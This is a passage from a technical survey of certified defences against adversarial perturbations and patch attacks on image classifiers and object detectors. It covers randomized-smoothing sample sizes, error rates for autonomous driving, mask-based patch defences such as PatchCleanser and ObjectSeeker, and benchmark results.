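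After that the radius grows slowly. Proving a radius of σ takes 40 unanimous replicas, 2σ takes 301, 3σ takes 5,114, and 4σ takes about 218,000. These limits apply even to a classifier that returns the same label for every input, whose true radius is infinite. If one replica in a hundred disagrees, the provable radius levels off at 1.16, the true radius for p_A = 0.99. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 replicas then adds only about 0.04.

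### The average cost of a smaller sample

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, worked out how much radius a smaller sample loses on average. They use the bell-curve shortcut to predict the trend, not to issue certificates. For samples of at least 30 replicas, the Clopper–Pearson bound lies on average close to

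p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n),

with z = 3.29 at α = 0.001. Putting this into the radius formula and simplifying for vote shares of at least 0.8 gives

(radius with n replicas) / (radius with unlimited replicas) ≈ 1 − 1.64z/√n.

The noise level cancels out. By this formula, 100 replicas give 46% of the full radius, 1,000 give 83%, 10,000 give 95% and 100,000 give 98%.

Seferis and colleagues then measured how much the average radius fell with fewer replicas, using the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained. Going from 10,000 replicas to 1,000 reduced it by 13% to 19% on CIFAR-10, depending on the noise level, and by 18% to 30% on ImageNet. Going from 10,000 to 100 reduced it by about half on both.

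In summary, they say that using one or two orders of magnitude fewer replicas commonly reduces the radius by about 20%. This is roughly right for one order of magnitude, but for two the loss depends on the starting number. The formula predicts a loss of 16% when going from 100,000 replicas to 1,000, but about half when going from 10,000 to 100.

In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), Seferis, Wu and colleagues derived the same formula under weaker assumptions and tested it on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They added noise to the image but not the text, and used a second language model to classify each answer as harmful or harmless. A hundred replicas gave about 60% of the radius that 1,000 gave, and about half of what 10,000 gave. Their proof tolerates mistakes by the second model, but it assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both directions.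 If the second model mistakes harmful answers for harmless ones more often than the reverse, it could inflate the vote for "harmless". The same approach would suit a robot whose model chooses from a fixed list of commands, because each command can serve as a label.

Some images can lose much more of their radius than the 20% average. The constant 1.64 no longer applies when the vote is almost unanimous. For unanimous votes, the table above shows that the radius falls by 35% when the number of replicas drops from 100,000 to 1,000, and by 61% when it drops to 100. These are the images with the largest radii. When the required radius is fixed, even a moderate loss of radius can reduce certified accuracy to zero. The CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 42% at radius 0.5. With 100 replicas, its largest provable radius is 0.38, so its certified accuracy at 0.5 would be zero.

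*Randomized Smoothing (almost) in Real Time?* suggests that the modest average loss could make real-time certification possible under suitable settings. But at 1,000 replicas per frame, a 30-frame-per-second camera still requires 30,000 forward passes a second. The formula is more immediately useful to a developer, who can run a small sample, estimate the radius a larger one would certify, and stop early if that estimate is below the required radius.

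### PREDICT and the choice to abstain

PREDICT classifies n replicas and compares the two most frequent labels. It calculates the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each vote these two labels received, would split at least this unevenly. If that probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the more frequent label; otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's is at most α. With 100 replicas split between two labels and α = 0.001, the more frequent label needs at least 67 votes.

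Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, proved that under mild conditions the test is valid even though the two labels are chosen after seeing the votes. In one of their examples, an opinion poll with several candidates, a pollster can check that the leader really has the most support with just a two-sided comparison with the runner-up, without correcting for the number of candidates. Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, also compare labels in pairs, but stop sampling as soon as the leader is clear.

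PREDICT can answer in some cases where CERTIFY cannot, because it only has to find the leading label. Suppose one label has 40% of the votes, another has 20%, and many labels share the rest. With 1,000 replicas, a lead of 400 votes to 200 is enough for PREDICT to return the first label, but CERTIFY abstains because that label has less than half the votes.

Clear images need very few replicas. At α = 0.001, eleven unanimous votes are enough, and a sample of 15 leaves room for one dissenting vote. If p_A = 0.99, PREDICT with 15 replicas answers 99% of the time. Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with σ = 0.25:

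| Replicas | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Using a hundred times as many replicas raised accuracy by four percentage points and the rate of wrong answers by seven. Most of the abstentions at 100 replicas were on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong, so using few replicas lost little accuracy on these unattacked images.

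### Certifying offline and predicting on the road

A developer can certify test images offline, with known labels and no deadline. Certifying 500 images with 100,100 replicas each takes about 50 million forward passes, and the developer has to repeat the run after every update to the network. On the road, PREDICT can supply the labels. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes it as needing much less computation when only the label matters. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported 0.15 seconds for PREDICT and 110 seconds for certification. In *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) say that 100,000 or more replicas are needed and conclude that this much computation is a problem for real-time systems such as autonomous vehicles. They are right that computation is a problem, but the figure of 100,000 is for certifying large radii,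 and a car that only needs a label can manage with far fewer.

This division of labour is possible because the certified radius is a property of the smoothed classifier, whether or not anyone calculates it for a particular frame. But the radius of the clean frame remains unknown while the car is driving. The developer knows only how common large radii were in the test set, and has to assume that frames from the road resemble those in the test set.

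The alternative is to certify every frame the car receives and abstain when the frame's certified radius falls below a required value r. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe this as the standard way to use a certificate. In their main ImageNet comparison, randomized smoothing uses 50 replicas to choose the label and 1,950 to compute the certificate. They consider this much computation often impractical for deployment and replace the certificate with a surrogate that needs little computation but has only a marginal guarantee.

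Certifying received frames also means that the car is guaranteed an answer under a smaller range of attacks. An attack of size d can lower the certified radius by up to d. A frame with a clean radius of 1.16 may therefore have a radius of only 0.56 after an attack of size 0.6, and a car that requires r = 0.6 would abstain. Even with unlimited replicas, the car needs clean frames with a radius of about 2r to guarantee an answer under every attack up to size r.

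Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. Even that is ambiguous when the sample is small, because a hundred replicas cannot certify a radius larger than 1.50σ for any frame. A certificate may be missing because the image is suspicious or because there were too few replicas.

### Close votes under attack

PREDICT needs few replicas on clean frames because the vote is so lopsided, but an attack can make it close. With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the guaranteed vote share reaches one half at 1.16. If the remaining votes all go to one rival, the leader's expected lead reaches PREDICT's threshold at about

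n ≈ z²/(4m²)

replicas, where m is the distance between the vote share and one half, and z is again 3.29. Telling a share of 0.6 from 0.5 takes roughly 270 replicas, and telling 0.51 from 0.5 takes roughly 27,000. Even then PREDICT abstains about half the time, since the count falls short of its average about as often as it exceeds it. Answering 95% of the time takes about twice as many replicas:

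| Size of the change | Guaranteed vote share | Replicas to answer half the time | Replicas to answer 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.80 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 70 | 140 |
| 1.04 | 0.60 | 270 | 600 |
| 1.10 | 0.55 | 1,080 | 2,400 |
| 1.15 | 0.51 | 27,000 | 61,000 |

With 270 replicas, the defence therefore covers attacks up to about 1.04 rather than 1.16, and at 1.04 it already abstains on half the frames. It answers 95% of the time only if the attack stays below about 0.97. Covering the last tenth of the radius takes by far the most replicas, and no finite number reaches the full radius.

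The loss in certified radius depends only on the noise level σ and the number of replicas used at run time. If P is the smallest vote share that this number of replicas can reliably detect, the designer has to subtract σΦ⁻¹(P) from every certified radius. For the system to answer 95% of the time, the deduction is 0.25σ with 600 replicas, 0.52σ with 140 and 0.84σ with 60.

Certified accuracy measured offline does not include this deduction, which can remove most of the radius. Suppose a developer certifies a frame at radius 0.5 using σ = 0.5 and 100,000 replicas, and the car then runs only 60. If 0.5 is the frame's true radius, a reliable answer is guaranteed only for attacks up to size 0.08. For larger attacks within the radius, the chance of a wrong label stays below α, but the car may get no label. These figures describe the worst case in the proof, and a real network may keep a larger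 lead under attack, though the certificate does not guarantee it.

### Error rates over hours of driving

At 30 decisions a second, a car makes 108,000 decisions an hour. An error rate of 0.001 per decision therefore allows up to 108 expected failures an hour, and up to a 3% chance of at least one failure in any second.

PREDICT should return far fewer wrong labels in practice. A wrong label has to lead the sample by a clear margin to be returned, which is very unlikely unless the true vote is nearly tied. With a true share of 0.6 and 270 replicas, it happens less than once in a billion decisions. CERTIFY can fail at close to the full rate for any vote share, but its failures are typically milder. The lower bound lands slightly above the true share, making the radius somewhat too large, which matters only if the size of an attack falls between the correct radius and the reported one.

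Such failures barely change a benchmark result. Suppose 245 of 500 test images receive the correct label and a certificate at the required radius, for a certified accuracy of 49%. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects this figure for possible false certificates. At α = 0.001, the corrected figure is 48%, with 99.9% confidence.

Drawing fresh noise for every frame keeps the sampling errors of successive frames independent. If the car acts only when three frames in a row agree, the chance that all three are sampling failures is at most one in a billion. Reusing the same noise would remove this protection. It could also invalidate the guarantee, because an attacker who learned the noise could design the attack around it. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore assume that the defence draws new noise for every input and that the attacker chooses the change without knowing that noise.

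A designer can also simply choose a smaller α. For unanimous replicas, the number needed to prove a radius R is

n = ln(1/α) / ln(1/Φ(R/σ)),

which grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the number, from 301 to 601 for a radius of 2σ. To permit only one expected failure in 1,000 hours of driving, α has to be about 9 × 10⁻⁹. The same radius then takes 804 replicas, and the minimum for PREDICT rises from 11 to 28. Close votes cost about three times as much as before, so telling 0.6 from 0.5 takes about 825 replicas instead of 270.

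Some computers cannot run even the minimum of 11 replicas between two camera frames. If each pass takes 5 milliseconds, only six sequential passes fit. Six flips of a fair coin all land on the same side with probability 1/32, so PREDICT can answer with six replicas only if α is at least about 3%.

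## Agreement among masked replicas against patch attacks

The Gaussian-noise proof covers only changes up to a certain total size, but an attacker can set the pixels of a sticker to any value. On CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels, a 5 by 5 colour patch contains 75 values. Changing them all from 0 (black) to 1 (white) produces an ℓ2 change of √75, or about 8.7. Even with σ = 1, certifying that radius would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ unanimous replicas.

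The same patch covers only 2.4% of the image, which is why patch defences mask regions instead of adding noise. A replica that hides the whole patch is identical to the matching replica of the clean image, so the attacker cannot influence its label. There are also few enough possible positions for a masked band or square that the defence can classify every replica. The vote count is then exact, so the certificate needs no confidence bound or error rate α.

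### One band of the image per replica

An early defence of this kind showed the network a random scatter of pixels. A scatter often includes part of the patch. In an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 patch, four random pixels include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time, whereas a 2 by 2 block that can wrap around the image edges overlaps the patch 25% of the time. There are also too many scatters to try them all, with about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to pick 45 pixels from a 784-pixel image.

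Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, let each replica show one connected piece of the image. In their most successful version, the piece is a vertical band s columns wide, and a special "no data" value replaces everything else. A band can start at any column and wraps around at the edge, so an image w pixels wide has exactly w replicas. A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 of them. Each touched band can at worst take one vote from the winning label and give one to the strongest rival, which shrinks the lead by two. The label is therefore safe if its lead exceeds

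2(m + s − 1).

For a 5 by 5 patch on a 32-pixel-wide image with bands of four columns, the patch touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, so the lead must exceed 16. Suppose the image shows a stop sign:

| Votes for "stop sign" | Votes for the strongest rival | Worst case under attack | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 17 to 15 | yes |
| 24 | 8 | 16 to 16 | only if "stop sign" wins ties |
| 22 | 10 | 14 to 18 | no |
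| 20 | 3 | 12 to 11 | yes |

In the last row, nine bands abstain because no label scores highly enough. A sampled defence that bounds only the winner's share, like that of Cohen and colleagues, could not certify this image. It would have to show that "stop sign" starts with more than 24 votes, so that it keeps more than half of all votes after losing eight.

Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against every 5 by 5 patch and classified 83.8% of clean images correctly, using 32 forward passes per image. An earlier defence based on interval arithmetic had reached 30.3% certified accuracy and 47.8% clean accuracy. When Levine and Feizi instead drew the visible bands at random and used confidence bounds, certified accuracy on their validation images fell from 57.4% to 50.4%, even with more than 10,000 replicas per image. Part of this loss came from sampling error and the rest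 from the stricter majority requirement.

Band width has much the same effect as the noise level in randomized smoothing. Bands of one column gave 73% clean accuracy and 51% certified accuracy, bands of four gave 84% and 58%, and bands of eleven gave 92% and 45%. A wider band shows the network more of the object, but the patch also touches more bands.

On ImageNet, a single band often shows too little of the image to tell a thousand classes apart. Levine and Feizi reached only 44.6% clean accuracy and 13.9% certified accuracy against 42 by 42 patches. Later versions use vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small tiles. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three of these, with clean accuracies of 69% to 71% and certified accuracies of 38% to 41% against 32 by 32 patches.

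### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) shows the classifier an image with a small part masked. Networks can usually recognise an object with a piece missing, so this works with any image classifier. The patch's location is unknown, so the defence needs enough masks that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it lies.

Trying a mask at every pixel would take tens of thousands of passes, but a mask larger than the patch can move more than one pixel at a time. If a mask of width M moves s pixels at a time, at least one position will fully cover any patch up to M − s + 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, masks 64 pixels wide can move up to 33 pixels at a time, so six positions per side are enough. That makes 6 × 6 = 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

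The defence then applies this rule:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If all these two-mask labels agree, return that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

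Suppose a patch on a stop sign produces "speed limit" under 34 of 36 masks, "yield" under another, and "stop sign" under the one that covers the patch. The defence tests "yield" by adding each of the 36 masks in turn to the masked image that produced it. One of these second masks covers the patch and changes the label to "stop sign", so "yield" fails. When the defence tests "stop sign" the same way, the first mask already covers the patch, so no second mask changes the label and the defence returns "stop sign".

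The proof requires that the base classifier label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. Under that condition, none of the three steps can return a wrong label:

- **Step 1:** A wrong label cannot be unanimous, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right one.
- **Step 2:** A wrong minority label cannot pass, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the right label.
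- **Step 3:** If the most common label is wrong, the right label is in the minority. The mask that covers the patch then passes step 2, so the defence never reaches step 3.

The argument does not depend on how the network behaves when the patch is visible, so it holds against an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

With n masks, a frame on which all labels agree takes n passes. Each minority mask adds up to n more, for a maximum of n². With 36 masks, this is 36 passes on most clean images and at most 1,296 under attack. At 5 milliseconds per pass, the time rises from 0.18 seconds to as much as 6.5 seconds, so an attacker who cannot change the label may still delay it. Many of these passes repeat the same pair of masks in a different order. A defence that stores its results needs at most 666 passes, which is also the number needed to certify a test image. Xiang and colleagues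 describe an alternative rule whose worst case grows only in proportion to n, though it somewhat lowers accuracy on clean images.

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. It certified 62.1% of images against any square patch covering 2% of the image, while band smoothing certified 14.0%. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for 64 by 64 pixel patches and 20.5% for 112 by 112 pixel patches, which cover a quarter of the image.

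In a test on 5,000 images, the full set of 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per image. Using fewer masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3%. Fewer masks have to be larger to leave no gaps. With two positions per side, each mask would be 128 pixels wide and hide a third of the image.

An older defence, Minority Reports, uses only one round of masks and raises an alarm when the labels disagree. With the same masks, it certified that an attack would be detected on 74.3% of images. One round can show that something is wrong, but not which label is right. An attacker could therefore trigger the alarm on every frame, and an alarm is of little use in a car without a driver to take over.

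### Attempts to avoid the second round

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to recover the right label in one round of masking. They place the masks so densely that at least k of them completely cover any patch. If the labels for all the masked copies agree, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree but one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label, since those votes presumably come from the k masks that hide the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

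For a 2% patch on ImageNet, CertMask reports a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a certified accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. But the proof does not support the comparison, because none of Lyu and colleagues' four theorems shows that the voting rule returns the right label. The theorems are all about geometry. They establish when a mask contains a patch, how many masks are needed, and how close their layout comes to the minimum.

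The rule can fail. Suppose k = 6, and the six replicas whose masks hide the patch all give "stop sign". If the attacker designs the patch so that one other replica also gives "stop sign" and the rest give "speed limit", then "stop sign" has seven votes. No label has exactly six, so CertMask returns the most common one, "speed limit". Correct labels on the clean image don't rule this out, because they don't limit what the network outputs when the patch is visible. The rule also requires *exactly* k votes, even though the theorems guarantee *at least* k covering masks.

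From the reported numbers, CertMask's certified accuracy seems to measure how often the network is right under each single mask. For a 3% patch, one grid of masks and the same grid repeated six times both scored 78.6%. Being right under each single mask is enough to detect an attack, and CertMask's 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports achieved for detection. Until somebody proves the voting rule, CertMask's result is better compared with the Minority Reports figure than with PatchCleanser's.

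The speed advantage is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues emphasise that their number of passes grows with n rather than n², but they give no running times, and their n is much larger. In their main ImageNet test, the masks are 48 pixels wide and the patch about 32, which leaves 16 pixels of slack. Covering each position 3 × 2 = 6 times then takes

(3 × 224/16) × (2 × 224/16) = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

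That is almost as many passes as PatchCleanser's worst case of 1,296, and CertMask needs them on every frame, whereas PatchCleanser usually needs 36.

PatchCURE, a 2024 successor to PatchCleanser, keeps both rounds but needs less computation for each masked run. It runs the early layers of the network once on the whole image, applies the masks to their output, and repeats only the later layers. This is safe only if a patch can affect just a limited area of that output, so each unit in the early layers must depend on only a small part of the image, which limits what it can recognise. Running more layers only once makes PatchCURE faster but less accurate and less robust.

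Defences that restrict the whole network in this way need only one pass. BagCert, one such defence, took 14 milliseconds per image in the PatchCleanser comparison but certified only 22.7% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. PatchCURE lies between these defences and PatchCleanser. Zhou and colleagues measured its clean accuracy at 81.4% and its certified accuracy at 53.4% against 32 by 32 patches, which cover about 2% of the image. That certified accuracy is roughly nine percentage points below the figure reported for PatchCleanser, though differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

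### Frames that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificates apply to clean, labelled test images, and Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee individual images outside the test set. A received frame may already contain a patch, so a certificate for it would have to show that changing any one patch-sized region leaves the defence's answer the same. If the frame does contain a patch, one such change would restore the clean frame, so both frames would get the same label.

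PatchCleanser's test cannot certify a frame on which a patch has fooled the base classifier. Without the true label, the natural test is whether every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked frame. If the patch has changed the unmasked label, the mask that covers the patch restores the right one, so the labels differ and the test fails. The frame then gets no certificate, even when the two rounds of masks recover the right label.

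*MRCert* uses different tests for clean and patched frames. If every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked frame, the defence returns that label, and certifies it if every set of three masks also gives it. If some pair gives a different label, the defence searches for a first mask whose label stays the same under any two further masks. It returns that label, and certifies it if some first mask keeps its label under any *three* further masks. The extra mask is necessary because the certificate must also cover a second patch added to the frame. One mask removes the existing patch, another removes the added one, and two more check that the label is stable.

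If a clean image keeps its correct label under every set of four masks, then the image and every patched version of it receive both the right label and a certificate. Zhou and colleagues call such an image round-trip certified. The table gives their ImageNet results, with VOT as the strongest band-smoothing defence in the comparison:

| Patch | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy on clean images | Round-trip certified |
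|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 × 16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 × 16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 × 32 | VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 × 32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 × 32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert and PatchCURE were also tested on 500 attacked ImageNet images. Where the patch fooled the base classifier, MRCert returned a correct and certified label for 35.1% of images with 16 by 16 patches and 24.8% with 32 by 32 patches. PatchCURE certified none of them. But PatchCURE returned the right label more often across all the attacked images, at 62.2% with the larger patches compared with 49.0% for MRCert. A car that acts on every label would therefore do better with PatchCURE, though MRCert could be useful in one that brakes or hands over control when a label isn't certified.

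As with other certificates, the label can still be wrong if the network misclassifies the clean frame. The tests also require a lot of computation. With 36 masks, there are 7,140 sets of three and 58,905 sets of four. Certifying the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

### Keeping an object in the detector's output

For an object detector, the most dangerous patch may be one that makes it miss a pedestrian. *ObjectSeeker*, by Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), is designed to prevent these hiding attacks. It draws k vertical and k horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced in each direction. For each line, it runs the detector twice, masking a different side each time. Any line that does not cross the patch yields one masked image without the patch, whatever the patch's size or shape. With the default of k = 30, this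 takes 4 × 30 = 120 masked passes, plus one on the full image.

The detector finds the same object on many masked images, so ObjectSeeker has to remove duplicate boxes. It discards a box from a masked image if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box with the same label from the full image. It then groups the remaining boxes from masked images by overlap, merges each group into one large box, and adds the merged boxes to those from the full image.

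An attacker controls what the detector finds on the full image and might plant a box there to get a good masked box discarded. The proof shows that the planted box would have to overlap the object. Suppose a pedestrian fills 10,000 pixels. On a masked image without the patch, the detector finds a box of 5,000 pixels, of which 1,000 lie outside the pedestrian. To get this box discarded, a planted box must cover more than 3,000 of those 5,000 pixels. At most 1,000 of the covered pixels can lie outside the pedestrian, so the planted box covers more than 2,000 pixels, or 20%, of the pedestrian. If the masked box is not discarded, merging can only enlarge it. Either way, the output contains a box with the right label on the pedestrian.

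This guarantee is weaker than a correct detection. In the main tests, Xiang and colleagues count an object as certified if the guaranteed overlap is greater than zero, so the box may cover only a very small part of it. The box may also be much too large, because the attacker can add boxes to its group. The guarantee also doesn't prevent a patch from making the detector report objects that are not there. A planner could therefore rely on the certificate to warn that a pedestrian is present, but not to measure where the pedestrian stands.

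Certified recall is the share of real objects that have this guarantee. It depends strongly on where the attacker can place the patch. The table gives results for a square patch covering 1% of the image, on two standard detection datasets. "Far" means that the patch is more than a tenth of the image's height and width away from the object.

| Dataset and detector | Patch far away | Patch nearby | Patch on the object |
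|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC, Swin | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO, Swin | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

Without an attack, the detectors found 80% of the objects on VOC and 60% on COCO, but a patch on the object removes the guarantee for most of the objects they can detect. The guarantee is equally limited if the patch may be anywhere. This is a serious limitation for driving, since an attacker can wear a printed shirt or put a sticker on a sign. In normal use, the defence lowered average precision by only about one percentage point.

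At 5 milliseconds per pass, 121 sequential passes take 0.6 seconds. Xiang and colleagues reduced the delay on VOC to 40 milliseconds with eight graphics processors and other optimisations. They also suggest running the defence on only some frames. A later section discusses the scheduling questions this raises.

### Size, shape and number of patches

All these proofs assume something about the patch, but the defences do not all need the information at the same time:

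| Defence | Patch size | Patch shape | Number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band smoothing | needed only for the certificate | any shape within the certified width | one |
| PatchCleanser, PatchCURE | fixed before use | any shape that fits inside the assumed square | one |
| CertMask | fixed before use | any shape that fits inside the assumed rectangle | one, or several close together |
| MRCert | fixed before use | any shape that fits inside the assumed square | one, with an extension to more |
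| ObjectSeeker | needed only for the certificate | any | one |

*Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticises band smoothing for relying on assumptions about patch size and placement that do not always hold, for instance in medical images with several irregular artefacts. The proof covers every position of a single patch, so the remaining problems are the size and number of patches. When a car halves its distance to a sticker, the sticker fills four times as much of the image, so a size limit that holds at 40 metres may fail at 20, a case examined in a later section. A designer can allow for this by assuming a larger patch. PatchCleanser still certified more images than earlier defences when its assumed patch area was four times the real one.

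Long, thin patches are harder for PatchCleanser because they do not fit inside a small square. Xiang and colleagues found six rectangles such that any rectangular patch covering up to 1% of the image fits inside at least one of them. Using masks for all six lowered certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images from 68.2% to 49.8%. Band smoothing with vertical bands handles tall patches as well as short ones of the same width, because the number of touched bands depends only on the patch's width, but it fails against a wide, flat strip that touches every band.

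A second patch weakens the guarantees further and adds computation. In the 32-band example, two separate patches can touch 16 bands, so even a unanimous vote could end in a tie. PatchCleanser has to apply its masks in pairs, and 36 masks require 630 passes in the first round alone. Its certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. For ObjectSeeker, two patches of 0.5% each reduced certified recall on VOC to 5.1% when they could lie on the object. This last figure is an estimate rather than a proof, because Xiang and colleagues checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions, on 200 images.

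## Benchmark results on images and the limit set by image size

Benchmarks for randomized smoothing limit the attacker's change by its ℓ2 size, whereas patch benchmarks limit the area the attacker can alter. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 has risen from 49% in 2019 to over 70%, mostly because developers have made the base classifier better at handling noise. But a camera image has so many pixel values that a change of ℓ2 size 1, spread evenly over all of them, moves each value by less than one brightness step.

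### Reading a certified-accuracy curve

Researchers measure certified accuracy by running CERTIFY on labelled test images. Certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. Jeong and Shin (2020) measured the following two curves on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*. Both networks were trained on noisy images, and the second was also penalised for inconsistent answers.

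| Radius | Noise training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.7% | 59.0% |
| 0.25 | 54.9% | 53.9% |
| 0.50 | 42.8% | 48.7% |
| 1.00 | 22.0% | 37.8% |
| 1.50 | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| 1.75 | 3.9% | 21.0% |
| 2.00 | 0% | 0% |

The value at radius 0 is the clean accuracy. In the first column, certified accuracy falls by about 21 points between radius 0.5 and 1.0, so about a fifth of the test images are classified correctly with a certified radius in that range. The second column drops suddenly to zero because the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 replicas at this noise level is 1.91. Many of the images still certified at 1.75 probably have a larger true radius.

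The area under the curve is the average certified radius, with misclassified images counted as zero. Consistency training raised this average from 0.525 to 0.737. But the resulting network misclassified almost seven more images in a hundred when there was no attack, and its certified accuracy was still slightly lower at radius 0.25. Which network is better therefore depends on the size of attack the designer expects.

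Certification takes so long that researchers rarely use a full test set. *RRISE* (2026) gives a time of over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 replicas each. Most ImageNet results come from 500 or 1,000 images, and some from 100. With 500 images, chance can move a result by about four percentage points in either direction, and with 100 images by about nine.

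Published tables also tend to report each radius at the noise level that gives the best result. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0, come from two different networks. The first uses σ = 0.25 and cannot certify a radius of 1.0 for any image. A car that runs only one of these networks therefore cannot match the published results at both radii.

### Why an ordinary network certifies almost nothing

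The theorem holds for any base classifier, so a developer could in principle add noise to the input of a network that is already in use. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Denoised Smoothing* with a standard ImageNet network, which certified 4% of images at radius 0.5 and none at 1.0. On CIFAR-10, a standard network certified 7% at radius 0.25. Its clean accuracy under noise was 10%, the same as a classifier would get by giving every image the same label, because the dataset has ten equally common classes.

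The network fails because it was not trained on anything like the noisy replicas. Cohen and colleagues note that, at moderately high noise levels, natural images and their noisy versions have practically no overlap, so training on clean photographs does not determine how the network classifies noisy ones. CERTIFY abstains if the votes scatter, but if they settle on a label that has little to do with the image, it issues a valid certificate for a label that is usually wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* shows the same failure on both datasets across several noise levels.

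### Training the base classifier on noise

Cohen and colleagues added fresh noise to every training image, at the same σ the defence later used. This training alone produced the 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With the defence, a ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 67%, compared with about 76% normally.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* added attacks to the training. The smoothed classifier's vote count has no gradient for an attack to follow, so the method averages the network's output scores over a few noisy copies and follows the gradient of that average. The network then trains on noisy copies of the attacked image. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 56%, with a clean accuracy of 65%. Training a CIFAR-10 network took 23.1 hours, compared with 4.6 hours for plain noise training.

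Jeong and Shin found a method that needs less computation. They show the network two noisy copies of each training image and add a penalty if its output for either copy differs from the average of the two. Training needs no attack and took 8.7 hours. The weight of the penalty controls the trade-off between certified and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a moderate weight raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.0% to 36.4% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9 points. Doubling the weight added another 1.4 points at that radius but lowered clean accuracy by a further 5.8 points.

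### Denoising before classification

A developer who cannot retrain the classifier can put a denoising network in front of it. Salman and colleagues first trained a denoiser to restore the original pixel values. It worked better when they trained it so that the classifier gave the denoised image the same label as the clean one. This requires gradients from the classifier, but if they are unavailable, the developer can train the denoiser on substitute networks. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, the denoiser trained with the classifier's gradients certified 33% of images and the one trained on substitutes certified 31%. Both did far better than the 4% certified without a denoiser, but worse than a classifier trained on noisy images. The denoiser trained on substitutes also works with commercial image-labelling services, and Salman and colleagues applied it to four.

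Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. Each step t corresponds to a known mixture of image and noise, so the defence can look up the step that matches its own noise level:

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t,

where α_t describes how much of the original image remains at step t. The model then estimates the clean image in a single pass. Running all the remaining steps would take far longer and made the labels less accurate. Carlini and colleagues suggest that this is because every additional step mixes in new random noise and can only destroy information about the original.

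The method certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 82.8%, using an ordinary classifier after the denoiser and no retraining. The classifier alone reaches 88.6%, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by about six points at this noise level. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy falls to 60.0%.

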